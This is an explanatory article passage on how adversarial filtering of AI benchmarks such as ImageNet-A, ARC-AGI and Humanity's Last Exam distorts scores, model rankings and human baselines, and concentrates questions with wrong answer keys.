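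Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found an even steeper rise on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that the image model ResNet-50 had misclassified. Among models better than ResNet-50, each additional point on the ordinary ImageNet test came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

Although a frozen test exaggerates progress on the questions the adversary failed, it misses progress on the ones the adversary mostly solved. Suppose a new version of A improves from 95% to 99% on the easy questions and stays the same on the others. It solves 32 more questions in the pool, but its score on the frozen test stays at 7% because the test contains no easy questions.

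So the same 13-point improvement can look like stagnation when people compare launch scores on successive tests, or like a breakthrough when they compare scores on one frozen test.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes that a model's tries at a question are independent, so earlier results don't affect the chance of success on the next try. If A's result on each question never changed, the second to fifth tries would remove no more questions. About 225 questions would remain instead of 136, and A would score zero on them.

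An image classifier with fixed weights behaves almost like this, because it gives the same photograph the same label each time. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) therefore made the filter for ImageNet-A stricter in another way, by also removing photographs if ResNet-50 had put more than 15% confidence in the right label. Language models are somewhere in between, because on a rerun they solve some of the questions they failed before, as the OpenBioRQ adversaries did.

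The example also assumes that the builders use the same pool both times. In practice, they often write new questions for a successor test, and writers learn what is difficult for the newest models. Suppose they write 1,000 questions for the second test, all of them hard. B still scores 5% on the survivors, but the yield is now 77%, compared with 13.6% for the weaker model A. Yields can therefore be compared only when the pools are similar, and correcting for the filter, which a later section covers, requires knowing what was in the pool.

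The example also assumes that the same groups of questions are difficult for A and B. To see how much this matters, suppose another model, C, also solves 78% of the pool. If C has the same chance as A of solving the questions in each group, it scores 7% on the first test. If C's failures are unrelated to A's, the surviving questions are like a random sample for C, and it scores 78%.

B's 54% also depends on how much its errors overlap with A's. If B's errors were unrelated to A's, B would score 91% on the first test. The example treats A's and B's failures as independent within each difficulty group. If B's remaining errors on medium and hard questions instead fell as much as possible on questions A had failed, B would score only about 43%.

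Bowman and Dahl object to filtering partly for this reason. A model can top the leaderboard of a filtered test by making fewer errors than the adversary, or just different ones. The questions that would reveal its new errors are no longer in the test, because the adversary got them right. They point out that developers could exploit this by training a model only on data that the adversary had not seen, so that its mistakes would overlap less with the adversary's.

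Real models' errors overlap a lot in some cases. *Natural Adversarial Examples* reports that the photographs in ImageNet-A, which fool ResNet-50, also reliably fool other models. Two models that apparently played no part in the filter for Humanity's Last Exam also scored low on it, which is consistent with such overlap. On the core of OpenBioRQ, by contrast, GPT-5.5 solved more than half of the questions that all the adversaries had failed. We can't tell from the score alone whether GPT-5.5 was better overall or made different mistakes.

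Overlap also affects how many questions survive a filter with several adversaries. Suppose six models each solve 78% of the invented pool. If their errors were unrelated, all six would fail a given question about 1 time in 8,000, and the pool of 1,000 would probably yield no test. If all six have A's chances in each group, about 127 questions survive. So adding adversaries makes a filter only a little stricter unless they fail on different questions.

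### Selection on the human side

Builders also select tasks that people can solve, which raises the human score in the same way that filtering for model failures lowers the model's score. *ARC-AGI-3* required at least two of ten people to finish a game. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of finishing a particular game. The chance that none of the ten finishes it is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9, or 12.1%. The game therefore has an 85% chance of passing and counting as solvable by humans, although seven in ten people would fail it.

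A game that failed went back to its developer for changes. Even if the developer changed nothing and ten new people tried it, the chance of passing at least one of the two rounds would be 98%.

The number of people who tried each ARC-AGI-2 task varied, which strongly affects the chance that at least two of them solved it. For a task with a 30% success rate, that chance is 9% if two people try it, 47% if five do and 85% if ten do.

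A test can be "solvable by humans" even if a typical person fails many of its tasks. For *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues recruited 946 people online to attempt the 400 public evaluation tasks of the first ARC-AGI test, with about ten people per task. With two attempts per task, people solved 60% on average, but 98% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. The best language-model system in the comparison scored 42%, which was 18 points below the average person and 56 points below the group's combined score.

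Both human figures are correct. The 98% is good evidence that the tasks make sense and that people can solve them. But it is a poor baseline for a single model unless the model is also scored on the best of about ten independent runs.

If builders select questions using both the model's results and people's results, they can create a gap between people and a model that are equally good. In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, the model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half and a 10% chance in the other. Suppose people have the same two chances, but which questions are easy or hard for them is unrelated to which are easy or hard for the model. People and the model then both average 50% on the full pool.

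Suppose the builders now keep only the questions that at least two of ten people solve. Almost all the questions that are easy for people pass, as do 26% of the hard ones. An individual would score 73% on the remaining questions, while the model still scores 50%. The builders then remove the questions that the model solves on one try. About 316 remain, and the model scores 18% on them in a rerun. An individual would still score 73%, although the builders can truthfully say that humans have solved every question.

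The designers of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 took only the first of these two steps, since they did not filter individual tasks against language models. ARC-AGI-2's other source of difficulty is its designers' judgement about where models are weak. No selection formula covers that judgement, so its effect could be large or small.

Regression to the mean affects the human scores as well. The 66% success rate that Chollet and colleagues report for people on the finished ARC-AGI-2 appears to include the successes used to select the tasks. A new group of people would therefore probably do slightly worse on the same tasks, for the same reason that an adversary model does better on a rerun.

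### What the test no longer covers

Even with a perfect correction for luck, a filtered test would measure something different from what the full pool measures. Bowman and Dahl argue that filtering can systematically remove questions that test skills the task requires but the adversary has already mastered. The remaining questions concentrate on a few difficulties and tend to be less varied.

Suppose a model D is as likely as B to solve medium and hard questions but solves only half of the easy ones. D solves 52% of the invented pool, and B solves 91%. Both score 54% on the first test because it has no easy questions, so anyone using that frozen test to choose between them would have no reason to prefer B.

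A model that can do the medium questions can usually do the easy ones, which is probably a fair assumption for models built in much the same way as the adversary. The assumption is less safe for a model trained on different data or tuned specifically for the hard questions, and the filtered test can't be used to check it. Bowman and Dahl's standard is that a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should bring similar improvements on any other reasonable test of the same task. In the example, an improvement of 47 points on the frozen test corresponds to 13 on the pool, so the frozen test doesn't meet this standard.

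Builders have good reasons to drop easy questions. Bowman and Dahl acknowledge that a test on which models score very high must be enormous to tell them apart. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes 5% of a model's errors, the same share as going from 80% to 81%, but researchers need about a hundred times as many questions to detect it reliably. The 800 easy questions in the invented pool of 1,000 add little to a comparison of A and B but use most of the computing.

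Average accuracy can also hide failures that matter. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) note in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that a classifier with 95% accuracy may still do badly in practice if most of the cases people encounter fall within the 5% it gets wrong. A filtered test is the right tool for finding and fixing those failures, but its score doesn't measure the model's ability on the whole task.

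Shirali and colleagues also modeled mathematically what happens when researchers repeat the cycle and train on the results. In each round, people find the current classifier's errors and add them to the data, and developers fit a new classifier to the mixture. If developers can always reduce the error rate on the data they are given to some small number ε, three rounds are enough to reduce the error on the original task to the order of ε². If ε is 10%, that is on the order of 1%.

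After three rounds, further progress isn't guaranteed. The new classifier can forget cases that earlier ones got right, and the procedure can't reliably prevent this. If some labels are wrong, the data also concentrates more and more on the mislabelled cases. The result about forgetting applies to classifiers trained on the collected errors, so it doesn't directly apply to a language model that only takes the test. But it suggests that the coverage problem gets worse if developers train models to do well on each new filtered test.

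## What have controlled experiments with filtering found?

The more a model's failures overlap with the adversary's, the more filtering lowers that model's score. Researchers can measure this effect by filtering one pool with several adversaries and running the same models on each resulting test. Phang and colleagues did this in 2021, and their experiment is still the most thorough of its kind, although the models it used are now several generations old.

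### Eighteen adversaries and four datasets

The study used four datasets whose makers had not filtered them against models. In MNLI and SNLI, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The 18 models were variants of BERT and its successors, and each was used both as an adversary to filter the data and as a model to be tested.

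The filter was a modified version of an algorithm called AFLite. Instead of checking whether the adversary answers an item correctly, AFLite checks whether simple classifiers can work out the answer from the adversary's representation of the item, meaning the list of numbers that the model computes when it reads the text. On MNLI, the procedure was:

1. Train the adversary on 10% of the training items, then record its representation of every item.
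2. Draw 50,000 of the remaining training items at random, train a simple classifier on their representations, and have it predict the answers to the other training items and to all the evaluation items. Do this 64 times with different draws.
3. Remove every evaluation item that at least 75% of the classifiers got right. Remove training items by the same standard, but at most 10,000 at a time, starting with the most predictable.
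4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on what is left, until fewer than 10,000 training items qualify for removal.

With most adversaries, the first round of filtering removed more than half of the evaluation items. The evaluation used separate copies of the 18 models, trained on the full training set. Even when the same model was used for filtering and evaluation, the two copies shared only their pretraining, the general training on text that comes before training on a task.

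On the unfiltered MNLI items, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Scores on SNLI also fell to just above chance. Most of what was difficult for the strongest model was therefore difficult for the other 17 models too, because they would have kept roughly their old scores if the models' errors had been unrelated.

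Models generally scored lower on tests filtered by stronger adversaries, but a few of the weakest models scored slightly higher. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on rules of thumb, which fail on items that a weak adversary leaves in the test but a strong adversary solves and so removes.

The effect was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance even after filtering with the strongest adversaries. The models hadn't yet mastered these tasks (the best scored 88% and 81% before filtering), and Phang and colleagues suspect this made it harder for the simple classifiers to find the easy items. But the filter settings also differed (each classifier trained on 10,000 items instead of 50,000, for example), so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the settings.

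### Rankings, relatives and disputed items

The filtered tests were poor at comparing models, which is what people mostly use benchmarks for. The ranking of the 18 models changed depending on the adversary used for filtering, most of all on MNLI and SNLI with strong adversaries. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the better models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order.

One reason may be noise. Phang and colleagues point out that all the models scored between 35% and 45% on the most heavily filtered MNLI and SNLI tests, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. The narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because 17 of the 18 models were already within 12 points of each other on MNLI before filtering. But the filtered tests were also much smaller, and sampling error is larger for scores near 40% than for scores near 90%. For example, the standard error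 is about 0.3 points for a model that scores 90% on 10,000 items, and about 1.5 points for one that scores 40% on 1,000.

When the filter used their own base model, nearly all the models that shared the adversary's pretraining fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. The weakest models had no room to fall. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, because random error would move some models up and some down. A filtered test is therefore unfair to models that share the adversary's pretraining, even if they were trained differently on the task.

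People also agreed less about the items that survived filtering. Five crowdworkers had labelled each evaluation item in MNLI and SNLI, and the majority label became the official answer. Average agreement was 88.5% on MNLI, 87.2% on the items left by the weakest adversary, and 73.2% on those left by the strongest. Agreement was about 91% on items removed in the first round, whichever adversary was used. The pattern was almost the same on SNLI.

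Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled (a later section covers wrong answer keys). They suggest collecting more labels for such items and testing whether a model can predict the distribution of people's answers. Scoring a model against a bare majority label makes little sense when two of five people chose something else.

### Items written to fool a model

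The same team ran a smaller test on two datasets whose items people had written while trying to make a model fail. One of them, ANLI, has the same format as MNLI and was collected in three rounds. Its writers tried to fool BERT-Large in round 1 and RoBERTa-Large in rounds 2 and 3. Phang and colleagues trained their models only on MNLI and SNLI. About half of the models performed at chance on round 1, and nearly all performed at chance on rounds 2 and 3, apart from the largest DeBERTa models.

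RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds of items written against it. Random guessing would get about a third of the items right, so a model that does worse must favor particular wrong answers. A separately trained copy favored many of the same wrong answers as the original adversary, which shows that these errors were not just bad luck on one attempt.

AdversarialQA asks a system to find the answer to a question in a passage. People wrote three sets of questions for it, each against a different adversary. Stronger adversaries again led to harder questions for every model, but the better models still did relatively better. Only two of the adversaries behind these datasets were among the 18 models, and neither was among the strongest, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about whether human-written items distort rankings as badly as AFLite does.

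A later study, *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024), compared people and models directly on items of this kind. It fitted a statistical model that gives each person or AI model a skill level and each question a difficulty, then estimated how likely an above-average person and an above-average AI model would each be to answer correctly. The study's score is positive if the questions favor people, and it is adjusted for disagreement among experts and for how well the questions separate strong from weak answerers.

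Sung and colleagues applied the score to four sets of questions meant to be hard for models, using ten models released between 2020 and 2024. Two of the sets, FM2 and Bamboogle, scored −0.07 and −0.21, which means they now favor models. An older set called TrickMe scored 0.13, and the team's own AdvQA scored 0.31. AdvQA scored highest partly because the team used the same score to decide which question writers to reward.

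### ImageNet-A

Image classifiers provide much more data on overlapping failures, because researchers have run hundreds of them on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Its makers downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet categories from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They showed ten crops of each photograph to two versions of ResNet-50 and discarded the photograph if either version got any crop right. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter. Limiting how often the same confusion could appear reduced these to 1,452, and people then picked 80 clear ones. The finished set has 7,500 photographs, and *Natural Adversarial Examples* estimates human accuracy at about 90%.

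The same paper reports that a ResNet-50 retrained from scratch scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal photographs of these categories. Retraining changes all of a network's weights, so if the original failures had been accidents of one training run, the new network would have classified many of those images correctly. The failures must have come from something the two networks shared, such as their design or their training data. Additional training on 80% of ImageNet-A didn't clearly improve accuracy on the other 20%.

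Taori and colleagues ran 204 classifiers on ImageNet-A and plotted their scores against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, while scores rose steeply with accuracy among models above it. The weaker models therefore failed almost everything ResNet-50 failed. If their errors had been unrelated to ResNet-50's, they would have scored about as well on ImageNet-A as on other photographs.

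For comparison, the team also used test sets that nobody had filtered against a model, such as new photographs of the same categories. Scores on these dropped less at first, but later models closed the gap slowly. The team concluded that adversarial filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder test in the long run.

Most of the classifiers in that study were trained on the same labelled ImageNet photographs as ResNet-50. Newer models trained on images paired with captions don't follow the same curve. The table combines the earlier figures for ResNet-50 with results from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026).

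| Model | Training material | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labelled ImageNet photographs | 76% | 2% |
| Small CLIP models | Images with captions | 64–67% | 44–45% |
| SigLIP, small | Images with captions | 76% | 45% |
| Perception Encoder, small | Images and videos with captions | 78% | 62% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | Images and videos with captions | 84% | 89% |
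| Perception Encoder, large | Images and videos with captions | 85% | 93% |

The small SigLIP model is no better than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, but it scores 45% on ImageNet-A, compared with ResNet-50's 2%. The CLIP models are worse than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and still score 44% or more on ImageNet-A. The sharp bend at ResNet-50's accuracy therefore applies to models trained much as ResNet-50 was, and a model trained differently can avoid many of ResNet-50's failures without being more accurate overall. Part of the advantage may come from having seen ImageNet-A's photographs in training, since they were on public websites and caption-trained models learn from billions of web images.

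The best score in the table, 92.6% before rounding, is slightly above the estimate for people. The same model scores 85% on ordinary photographs, but that test has 1,000 categories, many of them easy to confuse, while ImageNet-A has 200, chosen so that a mistake would be glaring, so these scores don't show that ImageNet-A's photographs have become the easier ones. ImageNet-A no longer separates the largest models well, but it still separates smaller ones, and researchers still use it. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a model trained without labels or captions, treats it as one of its hard tests and reports a result just below that of Bolya and colleagues' model.

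### Tests with recent language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full 2021 design with current language models. In that design, one pool is filtered with many adversaries, and every model is run on every resulting dataset. Recent work covers parts of it.

The closest study is *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2025). They filtered three multiple-choice tests using seven openly available models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. They counted an item as easy only if all seven models answered it correctly with more than 80% confidence, and they removed all but a random tenth of the easy items. They also removed near-duplicates and items that all seven models could answer without seeing the question.

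Filtering shrank the AI2 Reasoning Challenge by 69%, the MMLU test of academic subjects by 43%, and CommonsenseQA by 34%. Scores fell moderately. The top model's score dropped from 94% to 83% on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge and from 84% to 74% on MMLU.

The rankings hardly changed, unlike in the 2021 experiment. Across 29 models, the rank correlation between the full and filtered tests (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order) was between 0.95 and 0.98. A correlation of 0.95 means that about ten of the 406 possible pairs of models swapped places.

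Some of this stability follows from the filtering rule. Removing an item that all seven models answer correctly takes one right answer away from each, so it can't change their order. The rule doesn't guarantee this for the other models in the comparison, and their results suggest that removing items every strong model finds easy does little harm to rankings, while keeping only items one strong model finds hard can change them substantially. Gupta and colleagues also tried, without success, to find and remove items with wrong official answers, and they warn that such items may make up a larger share of the filtered tests.

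The results also show how much of its effect an old filter can lose. The hard set of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge contains only questions that two simple programs failed in 2018. But 55% of those questions were easy for all seven models, and the full procedure removed 60% of the hard set, compared with 73% of the easy set.

Selection can also hide differences between more recent models. On the selected grammar items of *M-GATE*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both scored 0.36, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the unselected items, Gemini scored 0.94 and Claude scored 0.89. The unselected set contained only easy items, which at most one of the five adversaries had got wrong.

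Other work gives an idea of how much current models' failures overlap. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a study using multiple-choice questions in English and Indian languages, the correlation between two models' right and wrong answers was between 0.40 and 0.52, depending on the pair. If two models have the same accuracy p and their results correlate at r, the second model's expected score on the questions the first one fails is

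p × (1 − r)

The average accuracy on the study's English questions was 62%. For two models at that level, the formula gives the second model a score of 30% to 37% on the questions the first got wrong. The second model would keep its 62% if the two models' errors were unrelated, and would score zero if they were identical. A filter built on one current model should therefore roughly halve the score of an equally good model, while leaving it well above the adversary's.

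Adding adversaries removes more of the questions an outside model can solve, but not all of them. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) tested five models with built-in web search on difficult research questions. Between them, the models solved 179 questions, and 49 of those were solved by only one model. If a builder had used four of the models as adversaries and kept only the questions that all four failed, the fifth would still have solved about ten, averaged over the five possible choices of the fifth model. Some of those successes were probably luck, since the count compares single runs. The outside models' results on OpenBioRQ, described earlier, suggest the same pattern.

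### What the older models can tell us about today's

The fall in the 2021 experiment, from around 90% to below 45%, is unlikely to be the same size for current models. The models in that experiment had trained on many items from the dataset used to test them, and they chose among fixed labels. Current models usually get no such training, can reason at length before answering, and may answer differently on a second try. AFLite also differs from the filter used for Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers simply checked the models' answers.

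Other findings depend less on the kind of model. Rankings based on near-chance scores are noisy, whatever produced the scores. A strong adversary also tends to leave disputed items in the benchmark, because it solves more of the clear ones, so filtering removes more of them.

The penalty for sharing the adversary's pretraining is harder to apply outside these experiments, because developers rarely publish enough detail to show which models share it. Models with the same brand name may have little in common, and models from different companies may have learned from much the same text. The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam show no obvious penalty, since the adversaries scored in the same range as the other models, but every score was so close to zero that a moderate penalty would be hard to see.

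None of these experiments measured the effect of designing tasks around known weaknesses. The makers of ARC-AGI-2 designed their tasks this way instead of filtering individual tasks against language models. Any bias from this kind of design would be against models that share those weaknesses.

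## How many of the surviving questions have wrong answers?

If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that works out the right answer is marked wrong. A filter that selects questions models fail then keeps that question along with the hard ones. Questions with wrong official answers therefore make up a larger share of the finished test than of the candidate pool.

Let e be the share of questions in the pool that have a wrong key, and let s be the share of the sound questions that the adversary models solve. If the models never give the same wrong answer as the key, every question with a wrong key survives, and so does a fraction 1 − s of the sound ones. The chance that a surviving question has a wrong key is then

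P(wrong key | kept) = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

If 30 questions in a pool of 1,000 have wrong keys, e is 3%. If the adversaries solve 81% of the 970 sound questions, about 184 sound questions survive along with the 30 bad ones, and questions with wrong keys make up 14% of the test. If the adversaries solve 95%, only about 49 sound questions survive and the share rises to 38%. At 99%, it would be 76%.

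The bottom of the fraction is the yield, so the filter multiplies the pool's error rate by one over the yield. For Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of logged attempts got past the models, so the factor is about five before any human review. A filter that removes fewer questions raises the error rate less. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the testing company's methods, includes a hard subset of 40 problems from a 70-problem science benchmark called CritPt v2. The subset leaves out only the 30 problems that seven leading models solved in all five attempts, so the share of wrong keys can rise by a factor of at most 1.75.

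A stronger adversary raises the share of surviving questions that have wrong answer keys. Suppose someone adds ten questions with wrong keys to the invented pool used earlier to compare models A and B. Filtering with A keeps 136 sound questions, so the ten make up 7% of that test. Filtering with B keeps only 39, so they make up about 20%. The second test would seem harder partly because right answers to a fifth of its questions would be marked wrong.

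Wrong answer keys are concentrated in the same way on MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and in 61 cases the answer the models shared was right. These 63 questions were 1.2% of all those tested but 91% of those disputed.

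### Two things that reduce the share

Models do sometimes match a flawed answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and judged 30 of them mislabelled or badly written. One says that you had 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags of cookies you have; the official answer is 2. The models made about 19 errors each on the original questions and about 4 on the cleaned set, so a typical model missed the official answer on roughly 15 of the 30 flawed questions and matched it on the rest. If an adversary fails only half of the flawed questions in the pool, the 38% in the example above drops to 24%.

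Human review also helps by removing questions with wrong keys. But even if reviewers discard no sound questions, getting back to the pool's original error rate requires them to catch the same share of wrong keys as the models solved of the sound questions. When s is 81%, they must catch 81% of the wrong keys. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify every solution fully, so they may well have caught too few.

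ARC-AGI-2 is much less exposed to this problem, because it had a human-solvability check and no item-by-item filter against language models.

### What the makers and FutureHouse found

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept looking for errors after its release. They ran a bug bounty, which invited the public to report errors, until 21 March 2025, and settled on the final 2,500 questions on 3 April, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. Scale AI notes that the organisers replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool. The replacements had presumably passed the same filter, so they were about as likely to have wrong answers.

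The organisers also recruited students to solve samples of the questions in full. *Humanity's Last Exam* describes two audits of 200 questions each and puts the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. With a sample of 200, chance could move that figure by about five points either way. If every disagreement meant a wrong answer key and the reviewers had removed none, an error rate of about 3% among the submitted attempts would be enough to produce the 15.4%. If the reviewers had caught half of the wrong keys, the error rate would need to be about 5%. Neither rate seems implausible for difficult questions written by nearly 1,000 people.

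In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the research literature, published a less favourable result. bohaska (2025), in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, quotes its finding that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29% (plus or minus 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse blamed the incentive used to build the benchmark. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of vetted questions.

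In response, the makers arranged an expert review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so much of the difference between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may come from how many experts have to object.

They also gave reasons why disagreement doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. Sometimes one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that settled the question, and the others had missed it. Some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which the literature may not record. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while a reviewer may look for a source that proves the answer.

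These are fair points, and a published paper can be wrong too. But a model that gives the answer found in the literature gets no credit if the answer key differs, whichever is right. A question that specialists can't settle after looking into it is also poor evidence of a weakness in the model. The makers accepted that the test needed further work and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

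### The corrected versions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team had outside specialists judge each question, its answer and its worked solution, and had several leading models attempt the question eight times. Its own experts then made the decision. Two independent groups of experts proposed corrections for questions that seemed repairable. The team certified 668 questions unchanged and 1,143 after revision, and left 689 as uncertain because it couldn't establish whether they were valid.

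More than 668 questions were usable, because many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring. The team therefore reported scores separately for the questions where it had changed the question itself or the official answer. The table gives these scores as percentages for text-only questions, averaged over five tries. The last column is calculated from the others.

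| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected | Unchanged questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 19 | 49 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 47 | 20 | 50 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 43 | 14 | 52 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 39 | 14 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30 | 38 | 14 | 48 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 36 | 8 | 47 | 31 |
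| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 | 29 | 8 | 43 | 24 |

The scores also show roughly how many questions the team changed in a way that affects scoring. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the revised questions and 7.8 points on the whole test, so the revised questions must make up about 26% of it. The same calculation gives about 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Not all of the revised questions had a wrong key, since some revisions fixed notation or supplied missing information. But some of the 689 uncertain questions probably still have wrong keys.

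All seven models did better on the corrected questions than on the unchanged ones, and the weakest model did much better (43% against 24%). This would be expected if many flawed questions had passed the original filter because of their flaws and were never especially hard. Another possible explanation is that the team used models' answers to help find errors, so it was more likely to notice a wrong answer key when models could solve the question. The gains of 30 to 40 points may therefore overstate how solvable flawed questions are in general.

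The corrections broke a tie but otherwise didn't change the order of the models. Some gaps narrowed. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from about seven points to five.

It can be hard to tell an error from a disagreement. One corrected question was about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a draft model proposes words and the main model accepts or rejects them. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 1, because different computing routines on the same chip round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm. An engineer might defend the original answer as a description of real hardware. But a model that reasoned correctly from the algorithm would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question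 qualify for the benchmark.

In 2026, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of the test split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis, which now uses it instead of the full test in its main index, reports that the makers cleaned and refined the original questions with input from research communities. Artificial Analysis doesn't give an error rate for the new version. Scores on HLE-Diamond can't be compared directly with scores on the original, because both the answer keys and the mix of questions have changed.

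### The false ceiling

Wrong answer keys have little effect on scores near zero. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the final 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. If 15.4% of the questions were unanswerable, its score on the rest would have been only 9.5%. So errors in the answer key don't explain why the first scores were so low.

Wrong answer keys matter much more as models approach a perfect score. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every other question correctly scores about 90%, and the missing 10% looks like a persistent weakness.

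Progress also seems to slow before a model gets that far. On the same test, a model that solves 95% of the sound questions scores 85.5%, and one that solves 99% scores 89.1%. The second model makes a fifth as many real errors, but its score is less than four points higher. Wrong answer keys account for about 69% of the first model's apparent failures and 92% of the second's. If builders made a new "hard" test from the questions the second model failed, few of its questions would measure ability.

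For the original Humanity's Last Exam, the audits suggest a ceiling on scores of between 75% and 85%. The lower figure treats every question that Zhai and colleagues revised as flawed, and allows for models occasionally matching the original answer. The higher figure treats the makers' disagreement rate as the share of questions with wrong answers. A score well above this range would suggest either that fewer answers are wrong than the audits imply, or that the model had learned the wrong answers from a leaked copy of the test.

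### Errors in older benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues found the same problem on tests that researchers had largely stopped using. Scores on such tests often level off at around 90% to 95%, and people tend to blame the remaining errors on bad labels. To test this, the team ran several leading models on samples from 15 benchmarks of arithmetic, logic, reading, common sense and other skills, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and dropped badly written questions. This method misses flawed questions on which every model agrees with the key, so the true number of flaws is probably higher than they found.

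For 14 of the benchmarks, model errors could be compared before and after the cleaning. On eight of these, flaws in the benchmark accounted for most of the errors, between 75% and 93%. The share was 48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 5% on high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, and zero on two logic tests with computer-generated questions. The usual assumption about leftover errors was therefore right for some tests and badly wrong for others, and a score that has levelled off at 95% doesn't show whether the assumption holds for that test.

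Models still made real errors on most of the cleaned tests. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen because there is no spoon, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" refers to the pen instead of the coffee. Vendrow and colleagues also found that on questions about which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. They tested models available in January 2025, but current models still make some elementary mistakes.

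*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam above them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Almost anyone can check the answer to a question about steaming mugs, so wrong answer keys are unlikely to account for most of these failures.

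## What happened to the scores after release?

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 all started low and rose steeply within two years. Measuring how much of a rise came from better models requires comparing scores on the same items under the same conditions. The test is easier for a model that can search the web or look back at its own earlier reasoning, and some of the most widely quoted scores differ in whether the model could do so.

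### Humanity's Last Exam

In the paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, the adversary models scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a newer model that could not read images, scored 13.4% on the text questions. A year later, *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) listed leaderboard scores of 24.5% for xAI's Grok 4, 25.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 38.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

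Fable 5.2 had access to tools when it scored 74.2%, so that result isn't directly comparable with the 2025 scores. The makers removed easily searchable questions, but tools could still help because the public questions have been on the web since early 2025, and a model with search could find one along with its answer. We can't tell from these figures how much of the rise since January came from tools and how much from the model.

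On the January leaderboard, the best model was 12 points short of the 50% that the makers had thought plausible by the end of 2025. HellaSwag's makers were wrong by much more, but they underestimated how fast scores would rise.

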